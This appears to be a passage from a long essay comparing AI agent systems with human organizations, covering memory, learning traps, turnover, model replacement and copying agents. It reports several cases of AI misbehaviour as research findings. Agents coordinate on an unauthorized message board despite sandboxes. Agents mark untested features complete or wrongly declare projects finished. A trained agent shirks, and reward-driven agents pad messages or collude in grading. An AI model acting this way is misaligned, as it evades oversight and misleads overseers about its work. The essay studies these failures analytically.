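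Levitt and March note that learning quickly within a new procedure reduces the risk of a trap, while learning quickly about which procedure to choose increases it. In the example, if the new procedure improved by ten points per use, it would make up its losses by the fifth use instead of the ninth. An agent that thoroughly revises its file after each failure is therefore less likely to get trapped than one that makes small edits, while an agent that drops a procedure after a single failure is more likely to.

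*Knowledge Activation* (2026) applies March's warning to skill files and suggests three ways for agents to keep exploring. First, an agent works out its own approach when a task has no skill file. Second, it gets more freedom in low-risk work. Third, groups of users contribute new files based on what they have learned. The first doesn't help with a competency trap, because the trap arises in tasks that already have a file. The second is more promising, as long as the agent uses its freedom to try a new procedure more than once.

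A developer could also avoid this problem in a way most firms can't, by having a copy of the agent practice the new procedure on nine invented orders overnight and then giving the improved file to the agent that serves real customers. This uses computing time, but no customer suffers from the early failures. Google's Dream-RSI, which Shivam also describes, tests new search strategies against records of earlier work without running the agent again. Google says this took up to 162 times fewer calls to the agent than one existing system. The records presumably can't show how well an entirely new procedure would work, since they contain only what earlier agents tried.

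### How long to keep old evidence

An agent's average success rate also lags behind its current ability. After eight uses, the new procedure's average is 67.5 percent, still below the old procedure's, although its success rate on the eighth use was 85 percent. Averaging only recent uses would show the improvement sooner, but chance affects a short record more.

Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, simulated this tradeoff. A team chooses among three workflows. The standard one makes errors on 20 percent of tasks and the broad one on 16 percent. The specialized one makes errors on 8 percent of tasks in one half and 46 percent in the other, or 27 percent overall. In each of 48 rounds, the team checks samples from the workflows and then uses one workflow for 4,096 tasks. Each task is worth 1 unit, each error costs 3 units, and the team also pays for production and checking.

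The simulation combines six decision rules with three memory conditions and three environments. Three rules use a fixed sampling method, drawing mostly from one half of the tasks, equally from both halves, or more heavily where results vary most. The fourth drops the worst workflow partway through each check. The fifth compares the three sampling methods once and keeps the best one, and the sixth repeats that comparison every eight rounds. The team keeps the results of its checks from the current round only, from the current round and the last eight, or from every round so far. In one environment nothing changes, in another the specialized workflow is best throughout, and in the third it becomes the best before round 25, when its error rate falls to 8 percent on all tasks.

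The table shows the average value per task for the rule that samples equally from both halves.

| Evidence the team keeps | Nothing changes | Best workflow changes | Best workflow changes, last eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current round only | 0.452 | 0.583 | 0.712 |
| Last eight rounds and current | 0.479 | 0.576 | 0.722 |
| Everything | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.483 |

All six rules, including keeping everything, gave their best results when nothing changed and their worst when the best workflow changed.

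The arithmetic shows why the team that kept everything adapted so slowly. Before the change, it had 24 rounds of evidence that the specialized workflow failed on 46 percent of the harder tasks. After m more rounds at 8 percent, its estimate for those tasks is:

(24 × 0.46 + m × 0.08) / (24 + m)

The specialized workflow looks better than the broad one once this estimate drops below 24 percent, because averaging it with the 8 percent on the other half then gives less than 16 percent. That takes 33 rounds, but only 24 were left. A team that remembers only the current round and the previous eight gets below 24 percent in the sixth round after the change.

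Reconsidering how to sample added little. With the eight-round memory, the rule that repeated its comparison beat equal sampling by 0.006 per task in one set of runs. When Wang gave the equal-sampling rule the same extra checks, the difference fell to 0.002, which could be due to chance.

The simulation used no language models, and Wang chose all the error rates and costs. It also makes adapting easier than it would be for many agents, since the team keeps checking workflows that it isn't using. An agent that learns only from its own jobs would get no new evidence about the specialized workflow. Even if it forgot its old results quickly, it would be in the same position as the agent that tried the new procedure once and gave up. A short memory therefore helps after a change only if something makes the agent try the alternatives again.

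The simulated team also has to choose its memory rule without knowing whether the world will change. The reversed-facts test suggested withdrawing entries when new evidence contradicts them, rather than after a fixed period. For a skill file, saving the date and conditions of each test would help a later agent tell whether the evidence still applies.

### Four simulated firms over fifty years

A firm's memory may influence which businesses it considers, as well as how it works. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) had language models play four simulated firms, each in nine eras from 1990 to 2040. In every era, departments write memos about where technology is heading, a critic called the Red Team attacks their proposals, and a board decides what the company should become. A judge then scores the decision and adds lessons to a playbook that the firm must use in later eras. For the six eras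 from 1990 to 2020, the judge compares the decision with what really happened.

The judge scored the firm higher for recognizing the coming technology than for choosing where to build in all 24 of these historical decisions, by an average of 1.9 points on a ten-point scale. For example, one firm's memos in 1996 included a proposal to rank web pages by what people clicked on. Its board chose to build an exchange for business documents and kept the ranking idea as research, then dropped it in 1998. Ghosh argues that boards chose businesses they could enter with their existing assets, much as real firms stay close to what they already do well.

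That fits the competency trap, but the gap could have a simpler explanation. The protocol has three departments propose two ideas each, so a firm has six chances to name the right technology but only one to choose the right business. A firm whose board picked among the memos at random would also tend to name the right technology more often than it acted on it.

The playbooks differed a lot in content, and so did the firms' willingness to change:

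| Firm | What its playbook contained | Changes of identity |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 40 lessons, mostly on technology and markets | 8 of 8 |
| Second | 9 lessons on markets and buyers | 8 of 8 |
| Third | 9 lessons on buyers, regulated work and evidence | 8 of 8 |
| Fourth | 15 lessons, all on how to validate an idea | 3 of 8 |

The fourth firm learned to set a test before building anything, such as a rule to stop if fewer than three of ten support managers confirmed a problem. Every board adopted such tests. Over fifty simulated years, the firm ran small manual trials and never built a product. It still had the highest average score in the historical eras, because the scoring rewarded discipline and didn't measure whether the firm had reached the profitable part of the market.

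Ghosh concludes that the content of a firm's memory set its character. This may be right, but the fourth firm was also the only one with a critic, its Red Team, that ran in a separate context lasting through all nine eras. The critic set the numerical tests, and the playbook may only have recorded this habit. A cautious critic could have kept the firm in place even with an empty playbook.

The other three firms' record of eight changes in eight is also less striking because the instructions made reinvention the default and required firms to argue for keeping their existing business. The second firm isn't an independent case either. It reused the first firm's company names and ideas in the first four eras, probably because it could see the first firm's files.

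Ghosh, the study's only author, describes its four runs as exploratory. They weren't controlled, since the first firm ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and the others on OpenAI's Luna 6, with different arrangements of agents. In each run the same model played the firm and judged it, and that model already had information about which technologies had won. Scores rose during every run, but the judge's suspicion that the firm was using hindsight rose too, so the higher scores don't show that the playbooks helped.

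Swapping the playbooks would help to separate the effect of memory from that of the critic. Researchers could pause the fourth firm in 2008, replace its lessons with those the first firm had collected by then, and leave the critic unchanged. If the fourth firm then began to change its business in every era, the content of its memory would be the likelier cause of the original difference, whereas if it kept running trials, the likelier cause would be the critic.

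## Is replacing a model or resetting an agent like staff turnover?

When an employee leaves, the firm loses whatever she knew and never wrote down. Her replacement has to learn how the firm works, but may also bring knowledge that the firm didn't have. AI systems replace their members far more often than firms do, but each replacement can lose much less knowledge and often adds none.

### Three kinds of replacement

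Suppose an agent has spent three hours on a web shop's checkout page and its context window is nearly full. The harness ends the session and starts a new one on the same model. The weights haven't changed, so the new session has the same general skills, and it can read whatever the old one saved. But it can't access anything the old session worked out and didn't save, such as two fixes it tried and rejected.

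The harness could instead give the page to an agent with a different role or memory, such as a reviewer that keeps its own notes on payment failures. Or the shop's owner could move the system to a new model. The files would stay the same, but the skills, habits and blind spots of all the agents would change at once.

| Replacement | What stays | What goes | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new session of the same model | Weights, instructions, saved files | Anything the old session didn't save | Nothing |
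| A new agent with another role or memory | Shared files and usually the weights | The old agent's unsaved context, and its private notes if nobody passes them on | Different instructions, notes or tools |
| A new underlying model | Saved files, harness, tools | The old model's skills and habits | The new model's skills, habits and errors |

Starting a new session, starting a new agent on the same model and changing the model all differ from ordinary staff turnover. A new session resembles an employee who has kept all her training but can't remember working at the firm. A new agent on the same model is more like someone who transfers from another department. Changing the model is like replacing the entire staff at once with identical newcomers.

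A harness that changes the model can also give the new model the full record of the old session. This preserves more information, but if the old model had strayed from the goal, the new one may do the same, as happened in the simulated investment fund.

### Engineers who work in shifts

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long agent project to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner quoted in InfoQ (2026), calls every new context window "amnesia".

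Anthropic's remedy is a better handover. At the start, an initializer turns the user's request into a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script and a repository that records every change to the code. The list marks whether each feature passes its tests. Later sessions read the progress file first. According to the conference site AI Engineer (2026), the team stored the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text.

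According to a summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents without good handovers tried to build too much in one session, ran out of context halfway and left broken code with no explanation. Agents in later sessions saw a lot of existing work and wrongly declared the project finished. Agents also marked features complete without testing them from end to end. An engineer starting a shift could make the same mistakes, but she could also phone the colleague who worked the previous one.

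The comparison is less helpful on what a newcomer contributes. An engineer who takes over a shift has different training from the previous one, but a new session of the same model has the same blind spots as the old session. The new session may still do better because it hasn't seen the earlier attempts, which would explain why resets helped in long data-analysis tasks that were going badly.

Researchers have used factory shifts to find out where an organization keeps its knowledge. Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991), in *Organizational Learning Curves*, tested whether a plant's technology embodies what the plant has learned. A second shift that uses the same machines should benefit fully from the first shift's experience if the technology holds all of that knowledge, but should start behind if the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996), in *An empirical investigation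 of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer*, asked the same question about a plant that introduced a second shift.

Developers could test what an agent loses in a reset by stopping a project halfway and giving the next task both to a fresh session with the project's files and to a copy of the session that did the first half. If the fresh session were slower, the difference would come from knowledge that existed only in the old context window. A factory's second shift might be slower just because its workers are weaker, but here both sessions would have the same weights.

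Giving the work to an agent with another role is a bit different, because the newcomer doesn't need everything its predecessor knew. Anthropic later divided long projects among agents for planning, generation and evaluation. An evaluator may judge the checkout page better if it hasn't read the writer's reasons for believing it works. But replacing an agent that keeps private notes can cause trouble for the rest of the team. If the shop's payments agent starts over with empty notes, the other agents' directory of who knows what will still list it as the one to ask about payments.

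### How fast do organizations forget?

The best-known measurement of organizational forgetting comes from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, modeled a yard's stock of knowledge as follows:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of knowledge after month t, q(t) is the yard's output that month, and λ is the share of the previous month's knowledge that remains. In an ordinary learning curve λ is 1, so a ship from two years ago counts as much as one from last week. Argote and colleagues estimated a λ of about 0.75, so a yard lost about a quarter of its knowledge every month. A yard that stopped building ships would have about 3 percent (0.75¹²) of its knowledge left after a year.

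Even if a yard kept building at a constant rate, its stock of knowledge would level off at q / (1 − λ), where each month's losses equal its gains. A yard that built ten ships a month would never have more than 40 ships' worth of knowledge.

Labor turnover didn't explain the loss when Argote and colleagues added hiring and departure rates to their model, even though the yards hired and lost workers constantly. One possible reason is that the yards had divided the work into simple jobs that new people could learn quickly.

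The 3 percent figure may be far too low. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built a new dataset from National Archives records, which let him control for changes in what the yards were building. He found much slower forgetting than earlier studies had, and concluded that the rate "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post, quotes an estimate of 3 to 6 percent a month from Thompson's work. At those rates, a yard would keep 48 to 69 percent of its knowledge after a year without production.

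Turnover matters more in some other industries. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used data on ambulance companies and their workforce to separate the effect of people leaving from the effect of skills fading. According to the abstract, turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting as skill decay did.

The Minneapolis Fed describes a study of production costs for two aircraft, the MD-80 and the Lockheed L-1011, before and after labor strikes in which supervisors and managers took the workers' places on the line. Costs rose slightly around the time of the strike, then quickly returned to their usual level. The economists explain this by saying that an organization forgets less if its managers know how to do the work.

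These findings are compatible if turnover does the most damage when the people who leave take knowledge with them. Much of an ambulance crew's knowledge is probably skill and judgment, which leave with the crew. In the aircraft factories, some of the people who knew how to build the planes stayed.

An agent with frozen weights doesn't lose skill from lack of practice, and its saved files don't fade. If a system stops for a year and then restarts with the same model, files and tasks, it should do as well as before, so its λ in the formula would be 1. Knowledge in an agent system loses value in other ways, such as when the facts change, when a harness summarizes its own summaries, or when the developer changes the model. A developer could restore the old system and introduce these changes one at a time, whereas Argote and colleagues had to infer the yards' forgetting from production records.

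The formula can also describe handovers if t counts sessions instead of months. Suppose each session adds one unit of knowledge and rewrites the project's notes, and 90 percent of the existing knowledge survives each rewrite. The stock can't exceed ten units, even after the nearly 2,000 sessions that Carlini's compiler took. If 99 percent survives, the limit is 100 units. On a long project, better handovers could therefore matter more than additional sessions. Storing facts in files that nobody rewrites would avoid this loss.

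### March's simulation of turnover

Turnover can also help an organization, and the classic argument for this is the simulation in James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. In the simulation, reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of the organization's 50 members starts with random beliefs about these facts, and each belief can be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The organization also has a code, meaning its shared rules and accepted truths, which starts at 0 for every fact.

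Neither the members nor the code can observe reality. Instead, they influence each other in every period:

- Where the code has an opinion and a member disagrees, the member adopts the code's belief with probability p₁. This is the socialization rate.
- The code moves toward the majority view among members who are right about more facts than the code is. On each fact, let k be the number of these members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If k is positive, the code keeps its belief with probability (1 − p₂)^k.

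For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and five of the better-informed members disagree with the code while two agree, k is 3. The code's belief then has a 12.5 percent chance of staying the same.

With no turnover, the members and the code eventually agree on everything, and after that nothing changes, even where they are wrong. The organization ends up knowing more if socialization is slow, because the code can learn only from members who disagree with it, and fast socialization removes the disagreement too early.

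March then gave each member a probability p₃ of leaving in each period. Replacements started with random beliefs, so on average they knew less than the people they replaced. When socialization was slow, turnover made the code less accurate after 20 periods, but when socialization was fast, a moderate amount of turnover improved it. A few recruits happened to be right where the code was wrong, and the code learned from them. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds other features of real organizations to the simulation, also finds that a low level of turnover helps and partly offsets the harm from fast socialization.

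Turnover helps more when the world changes. March gave each fact a probability p₄ = 0.02 of switching to its opposite in each period. A belief that is right today and never changes then has a probability of (1 + 0.96^t) / 2 of being right after t periods, which is about 56 percent after 50 periods. Without turnover, the accuracy of the code rose at first and then fell to the level of chance, because everyone had come to share outdated beliefs. When each member had a 10 percent chance of leaving in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

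All four parameters have a counterpart in AI systems, but some of March's other assumptions may not hold:

| Part of the simulation | Counterpart in an AI system | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| p₁, socialization | How reliably agents follow shared memory and skill files | Close |
| p₂, learning by the code | How readily the system revises shared memory after agents' work | Close, if the system has such a process |
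| p₃, turnover | How often sessions, agents or models get replaced | Close for the rate, but not always for the effect |
| p₄, change in the world | How often facts, tools or the user's wishes change | Close |
| Recruits with random beliefs | New agents that differ from the old ones | Missing when new sessions run on the same model |
| Members who know more than the code | Agents whose answers pass a reliable test | Present only where someone can check the answers |

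The comparison with staff turnover depends most on how much the recruits differ from one another. In March's simulation, each recruit has a one-in-three chance of holding the right belief about a given fact, so the chance that at least one of ten recruits holds it is 98 percent. If the ten recruits were copies of one model with identical beliefs, that chance would be one in three. Real copies vary a little between attempts, but the experiments on shared errors showed that even different models make many of the same mistakes.

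Restarting sessions of one model therefore shouldn't bring the benefit March found. Each new session also reads the shared memory before starting work, which amounts to very fast socialization. A developer who wants fresh ideas could have a few sessions work on the problem before reading the memory, or run some agents on another model.

Changing the underlying model does bring in different beliefs, but all the members change at once and hold the same beliefs. March's rule would handle this badly. Suppose the code is right about 18 facts and all 50 members become copies of a new model that is right about 20. Every copy is more accurate than the code, so k is 50 wherever they disagree with it. The code would almost certainly adopt all of the model's beliefs, even where the code had been right. If the new model were right about only 17 facts, the code would adopt none of its beliefs, even the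 correct ones. A real system should test disputed entries one by one instead of deferring to whichever source is better overall.

March's simulation also assumes that the code can hold everything worth knowing. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) drops this assumption. Members of the simulated organization can learn directly from each other, and some of their knowledge can't be written into the code. When someone with such knowledge leaves a firm, there may be nobody left to teach it. A new session of the same model has all the tacit skill of the previous one, because that skill is in the weights. Changing the model replaces that skill with the new model's, which may be better or worse, and the notes can't restore the old skill.

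### Stores that work by the book

Firms can limit the damage from turnover by making the work depend less on who does it. In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, Ton and Huckman (2008) studied 48 months of data from the U.S. stores of a large retail chain and found that, on average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The relationship was weaker in stores with high process conformance, meaning managers tried to reduce variation and have staff follow prescribed standards.

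This evidence is observational, and managers who enforce standards may also be better at training or scheduling, which would reduce the damage too. But the mechanism is plausible, since a new cashier can handle a return on her first day if the steps are always the same and are written down.

Agent systems with good skill files, tests and start-up scripts already have that mechanism. It may even work better there, because an agent reads the manual in seconds and rereads it at the start of every session. A developer can arrange the work so that the next session needs very little from the old context window, rather than trying to preserve all of it. If every change to the shop has to pass the same tests, a new session doesn't need to know which tests its predecessor ran by hand. Agents sometimes misapply or ignore their skill files, though, so someone should still check that they follow the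 procedure.

Standard procedures may also affect how much turnover is best. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) compared 30 divisions of one agency. For tasks with many prescribed standards and rules, performance was highest at a moderate level of turnover. This fits March's result that some turnover helps when newcomers quickly adopt the organization's beliefs, although the pattern could have other causes. If turnover helped because newcomers brought different knowledge, restarting identical sessions more often won't produce the same benefit.

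### Norms that outlast their founders

A group can keep a practice after everyone who started it has left. Jacobs and Campbell tested this in 1961 with an optical illusion, in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People are unsure how far it seems to move, so others can easily influence their answers.

*Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (MacNeil and Sherif, 1976) describes and extends Jacobs and Campbell's original experiment. In one version, three of the four group members worked for the researchers and said that the light moved 15 or 16 inches. People without such influence said about 4 inches. After each round, a new person replaced one member, until all the researchers' helpers had gone. Some of the exaggeration remained after they left, but the estimates fell quickly toward the natural level. Jacobs and Campbell attributed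 this fall to each newcomer giving slightly lower estimates than the people they had learned from.

MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the false norm had been too extreme and too narrow to last. In their version of the experiment, the helpers gave estimates of either 9 to 15 inches or 15 to 21 inches. Groups without helpers settled at about 4.5 inches. For the period after the last helper left, the table shows the share of all estimates within the helpers' range and the median estimate.

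| Round without helpers | 9–15 inches: in range | 9–15 inches: median | 15–21 inches: in range | 15–21 inches: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 11.2 inches | 63% | 16.5 inches |
| 4 | 72% | 9.5 inches | 5% | 7.7 inches |
| 8 | 27% | 7.5 inches | 2% | 6.0 inches |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth round had ever met a helper. Even so, the milder norm shaped most of the estimates, while the more extreme one had almost disappeared. These results are rough because there were only two groups for each norm.

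MacNeil and Sherif also describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which groups of three people had to choose numbers that added up to a target, without talking to each other. The researchers assigned each group a procedure for choosing the numbers. Groups given a difficult procedure had replaced it with an easier one by the fourth generation, but groups given an easy procedure kept it through all 11 generations, even though other procedures would have been just as easy.

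Something similar could happen in a codebase that many sessions work on. A new session tends to copy the style of the existing code, but it also has its own default style, which corresponds to the natural 4 inches. A naming convention close to that default might last for hundreds of sessions without anyone writing it down, while an unusual one would probably fade unless the instructions included it.

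Replacing a model also changes how agents behave by default. An unwritten convention that lasted a year may disappear within a week because the new model tends to act differently. Before changing models, developers should write down the practices they want to keep, including those nobody has needed to state.

### Does a shared message board show survival?

Agents can also pass on plans and practices through a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents sent each other messages on an unauthorized board in July 2026, although they ran in isolated computing environments (sandboxes). The investigation covered seven days, and METR's report on it describes coordination on the board that continued for several days. A board like this lets an agent take up work that other agents began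 in other sessions.

This is evidence of continuity through shared text, but not that the group survived the replacement of all its members. To show that, investigators would need every agent's start and end times, and evidence that later agents continued the practice after all the original ones had stopped running. The number of agents and the length of the period don't establish this, because some early agents could have stayed active and kept the others following the practice.

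Even replacing every agent wouldn't prove that the board caused their behavior. The new agents might have behaved the same way without it, especially if they ran on the same model. Jacobs and Campbell could recognize the false norm because they also had groups without helpers. The equivalent control here would be new agents with the same task and an empty board.

Carlini's compiler is better evidence that work can survive the replacement of every session, since the project far outlasted any single session. But every session used the same model, so the project doesn't show what would have happened if he had changed models in the second week.

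### Handing one model's memory to another

Changing the model leaves the files intact but may make them less useful. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example from a harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled up, so the engineers added context resets. The resets were based on an assumption about the model's limits that no longer held when Anthropic used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5.

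Another Anthropic harness, designed to build complete applications without human help, divided the work into short sprints. The sprints were less necessary with Claude 4.6 because it could work coherently for more than two hours in one session, according to *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of Anthropic's work.

Notes can become outdated in the same way. A note such as "The date column holds the shipping date" describes the shop, so it helps any model that can read it. But "Stop after two features, because longer sessions go wrong" describes the model that wrote it, and a better model that follows it will work more slowly for no reason. Developers could label such notes with the name of the model they describe and retest them whenever the model changes.

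The best way to find out how much of a memory's value survives is to run the new model on the same tasks three times, each with different notes. Let N be its score with no notes, I its score with notes inherited from the old model, and O its score with notes it wrote itself from the same experience. If its own notes help, the share of their benefit that the inherited notes provide is:

(I − N) / (O − N)

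Suppose the new model scores 60 without notes, 68 with inherited notes and 80 with its own. The inherited notes then provide 40 percent of the benefit of its own notes. A negative percentage would mean that the inherited notes lowered the new model's score, and a percentage above 100 would mean that they helped more than its own notes.

Continual-ARC tested part of this, and its small student model did better with a stronger model's notes than with its own. So notes can help a model that didn't write them, at least when a stronger model wrote them. But when a developer upgrades, the new model usually inherits notes from a weaker one. It might recognize the bad notes, or it might rely on untested guesses like the ones Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded.

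Model replacements could be frequent. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into one index of language models' abilities. GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A system that always ran on the leading model would therefore change models about seven times a year.

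No developer has to do this, and a new leading model may be only slightly better than the last one. Suppose the shop's agents complete 100 tasks a week. With a new model they complete 90 a week until someone adapts the notes and harness, and 105 a week after that. If adapting takes two weeks, the shop completes 705 tasks in seven weeks, compared with 700 if it had kept the old model. If adapting takes three weeks, it completes only 690, and by then another model may be in the lead.

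## Which differences from firms would remain?

If a web shop's agents had good memory, learned every day, ran for months and used several models, they would resemble a workforce far more than today's agents do. But their owner could still copy an agent overnight, restore last month's version or look up almost everything it had done, and none of the agents would earn a wage or be able to resign.

### What an owner can do with agents but not with employees

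An owner can copy AI agents, which removes one of the limits on the size of firms. Xian and colleagues explain that large firms can become less efficient partly because they can't replicate good managers or unusual talent. Their other explanation, that communication gets harder as a firm grows, still applies to agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to communicate, and a hundred form 4,950.

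An owner can also branch an agent, which means running several versions from one saved state. This helps against superstitious learning, in which an organization credits a success to the wrong cause. If a shop sells out in December after lengthening its product descriptions, it can't rerun December with short ones to see whether the change mattered. Two branches of an agent could try both lengths in a simulation, starting with the same knowledge. In the real shop, though, the branches would have to serve different customers, so one might do better by luck.

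Merging the branches back together could spread tacit skill, which a firm often loses when an employee leaves. But agents that merge every night would have only a day in which to disagree, and March's simulated organization learned from its members' disagreements. It learned more when members were slow to adopt its shared beliefs, so his finding about fast socialization would apply more strongly to these agents than to people.

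Restoring an earlier state can bring back a skill that an agent lost through later training, so organizational forgetting matters less. Restoration also offers a new remedy for escalation of commitment. Firms sometimes hand a failing project to someone who didn't start it, but that person first has to learn about the project. An owner could restore the agent to the day before it chose the project, show it the results so far and ask whether to continue. The restored agent would know the background without having made the choice. It might still favor the project, since it has the same weights that led to the original choice. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo the emails it sent or the refunds it paid.

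Findings that depend on people not seeing what others do apply less to AI systems with near-complete logs. The fighter pilots Snook studied didn't know the helicopter crews' habits, whereas a program could compare two agents' logs overnight. Logs help less with superstitious learning, since a full record of December's sales still doesn't show why the products sold. They also become less informative once agents learn by changing their weights, because a log can record that an update happened but won't contain a description in words of what the agent learned from it.

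Finally, agents have no wages, careers or right to leave. Merton's officials clung to rules partly because their pay and pensions depended on it, so his explanation doesn't apply to agents. Ambulance companies lost more knowledge through departures than through fading skills, but that finding doesn't apply either as long as the agents' owner controls the weights. If the owner rents the model from a developer, the developer can retire it or raise the price, and the owner could lose all the skill in those weights in a day.

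### A hundred copies of one agent

If an agent has handled a shop's payments for a year, the owner can open a hundred new shops and give each one a copy of that agent. A human firm would struggle to find a hundred people that good, and would then have to train them. The copies have the original agent's expertise from the first morning, and the owner pays only for the computing.

The copies also have the same blind spots. Suppose the original has a 1 percent chance of misreading a new tax rule. Among a hundred independent accountants with the same chance, one would misread it on average, and the others could point out the mistake. With a hundred perfect copies, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them misread it, and otherwise none do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the copies are wrong, a hundred shops file wrong tax returns and no colleague is able to notice. Real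 copies vary somewhat between attempts, so their errors would overlap less than this.

Copying a memory can also duplicate obligations. If the original promised a supplier that it would order 500 boxes in March, every copy will remember the promise, and the supplier might receive a hundred orders. The owner would have to decide which copy is responsible for the order. The memory also contains a year of customers' payment details, which staff at the new shops may have no right to see.

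The copies then start to differ, a bit like employees who went to the same school but took different jobs. The one at a shoe shop learns about returns, and the one at a furniture shop learns about deposits. If the correlation of their errors fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the hundred copies would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent members instead of 1.2, according to the formula for effective team size. But the owner could no longer swap them freely, since the shoe-shop agent doesn't know the deposit rules, and the agents would need a directory of which copy knows what.

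The owner can slow the copies' divergence by merging them. If each of a hundred copies learns one generally useful thing a day, and no two learn the same thing, nightly merging could give every copy a hundred new lessons a day instead of one. It would also make the copies more alike again, so their errors would overlap more. One compromise is to merge most of the copies and keep a few apart as reviewers, which would know less but might notice errors that the merged copies miss.

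### Patel's fully automated firm

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that copying and merging would make AI firms unlike any human firm. He is writing about future systems that can do basically anything a person can, and is only 25 percent sure that his account is roughly right.

Patel's main example is Google. It could copy its best engineers a million times, including their tacit knowledge, and replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. These copies would review every code change and handle every negotiation according to a single vision. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and reabsorb what they learned. Patel expects models to exchange internal representations instead of text, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Google might spend $100 billion a year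 on computing for the AI chief executive alone, because one good decision could be worth billions.

An AI firm could also copy itself whole. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. An AI firm could copy a successful team along with its culture. Patel also draws on Coase's theory that firms exist to save the costs of dealing in markets. If AI firms can coordinate internally at much lower cost, they should grow much larger.

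Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, offer Patel's argument some support from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning isn't feasible because the knowledge it needs is scattered throughout the economy. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, AI codifies local knowledge that used to be tacit and helps decision-makers process more of it, both of which make central control more feasible. How strongly this supports Patel depends on how well AI captures tacit knowledge. In Continual-ARC, notes captured very little general skill, while training the weights captured more.

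Coordination would still use some of a firm's limited computing power, even among copies. If a hundred agents each spend a fifth of their computing on reading what the others did, the reading uses as much computing as twenty agents working full time. One agent working longer with the same total computing avoids this overhead, so using many agents makes sense mainly when the firm needs speed or wide coverage. Patel concedes in a footnote that agents may do better to keep communicating in discrete tokens, because the limit forces them to compress information into something useful.

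Confidentiality is another obstacle. Mega-Sundar is supposed to learn from every customer conversation, but a bank's merger advisers mustn't tell its traders what they know, and a consulting firm may work for two competitors, so firms keep such teams separate. Merging their agents' weights could undo that separation, and developers have no dependable way to remove one client's secrets from a model afterward.

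I think checking is the most serious problem. If one copy of the chief executive writes a strategy and another reviews it, the reviewer will tend to miss what the writer missed. Patel agrees that internal plans need an outside test, and he expects profits and losses to provide it. But profits arrive late and reflect thousands of decisions, so they rarely show which decision was wrong. He also expects a worse conflict between the AI management, which would know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

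Patel is probably right that copying would end the shortage of top talent in such a firm. His claim that it would also end conflicts of interest among the staff is weaker.

### Shirking without motives

A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests, such as an employee who wants to do less work. Patel says this problem disappears in a firm of copies. Liu similarly writes that agents don't defend their status or form informal coalitions. If these accounts are correct and complete, findings about shirking, promotion and office politics can't apply to agents.

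Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found behavior that closely resembles shirking in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a problem and another does the reasoning. Both agents run on the same weights with different role prompts, and training rewards them only for the final result. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or just summarized what the planner had written.

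Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model from using one agent's step and checking how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. Both agents contributed substantially before training. Afterward, the reasoning agent contributed much less than the planner, and the pair's score on a math test was slightly lower, at 74.4 percent compared with 75.0. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 percent, but the reasoning agent still contributed less than before training.

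The reasoning agent could become lazy without wanting to avoid effort. Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness to a formula that divides each attempt's training signal by its number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt both succeed, each turn of the shorter one counts three times as much. Training therefore favors short exchanges, and exchanges are shorter when one agent does almost nothing. They say the formula also penalizes short failed attempts less. But by the same arithmetic, training should discourage those attempts more strongly, so the formula seems to explain the laziness only through successful attempts. Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it, so there must be other causes.

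Other rewards produce other bad behavior. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a lead agent rewarded for parallel work may start helpers that do nothing useful, and agents rewarded for their messages may pad them. When a model grades another from the same family, the two can drift together until the grades mean little. In a firm, the useless helpers would look like empire-building and the unreliable grades like collusion, but in these systems a badly chosen reward is enough to produce both.

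The survey's main example of a remedy comes from the Kimi models, which can run up to 300 helpers. Kimi's developer scores the lead agent as follows:

r = r(result) + λ₁ r(parallel) + λ₂ r(finish)

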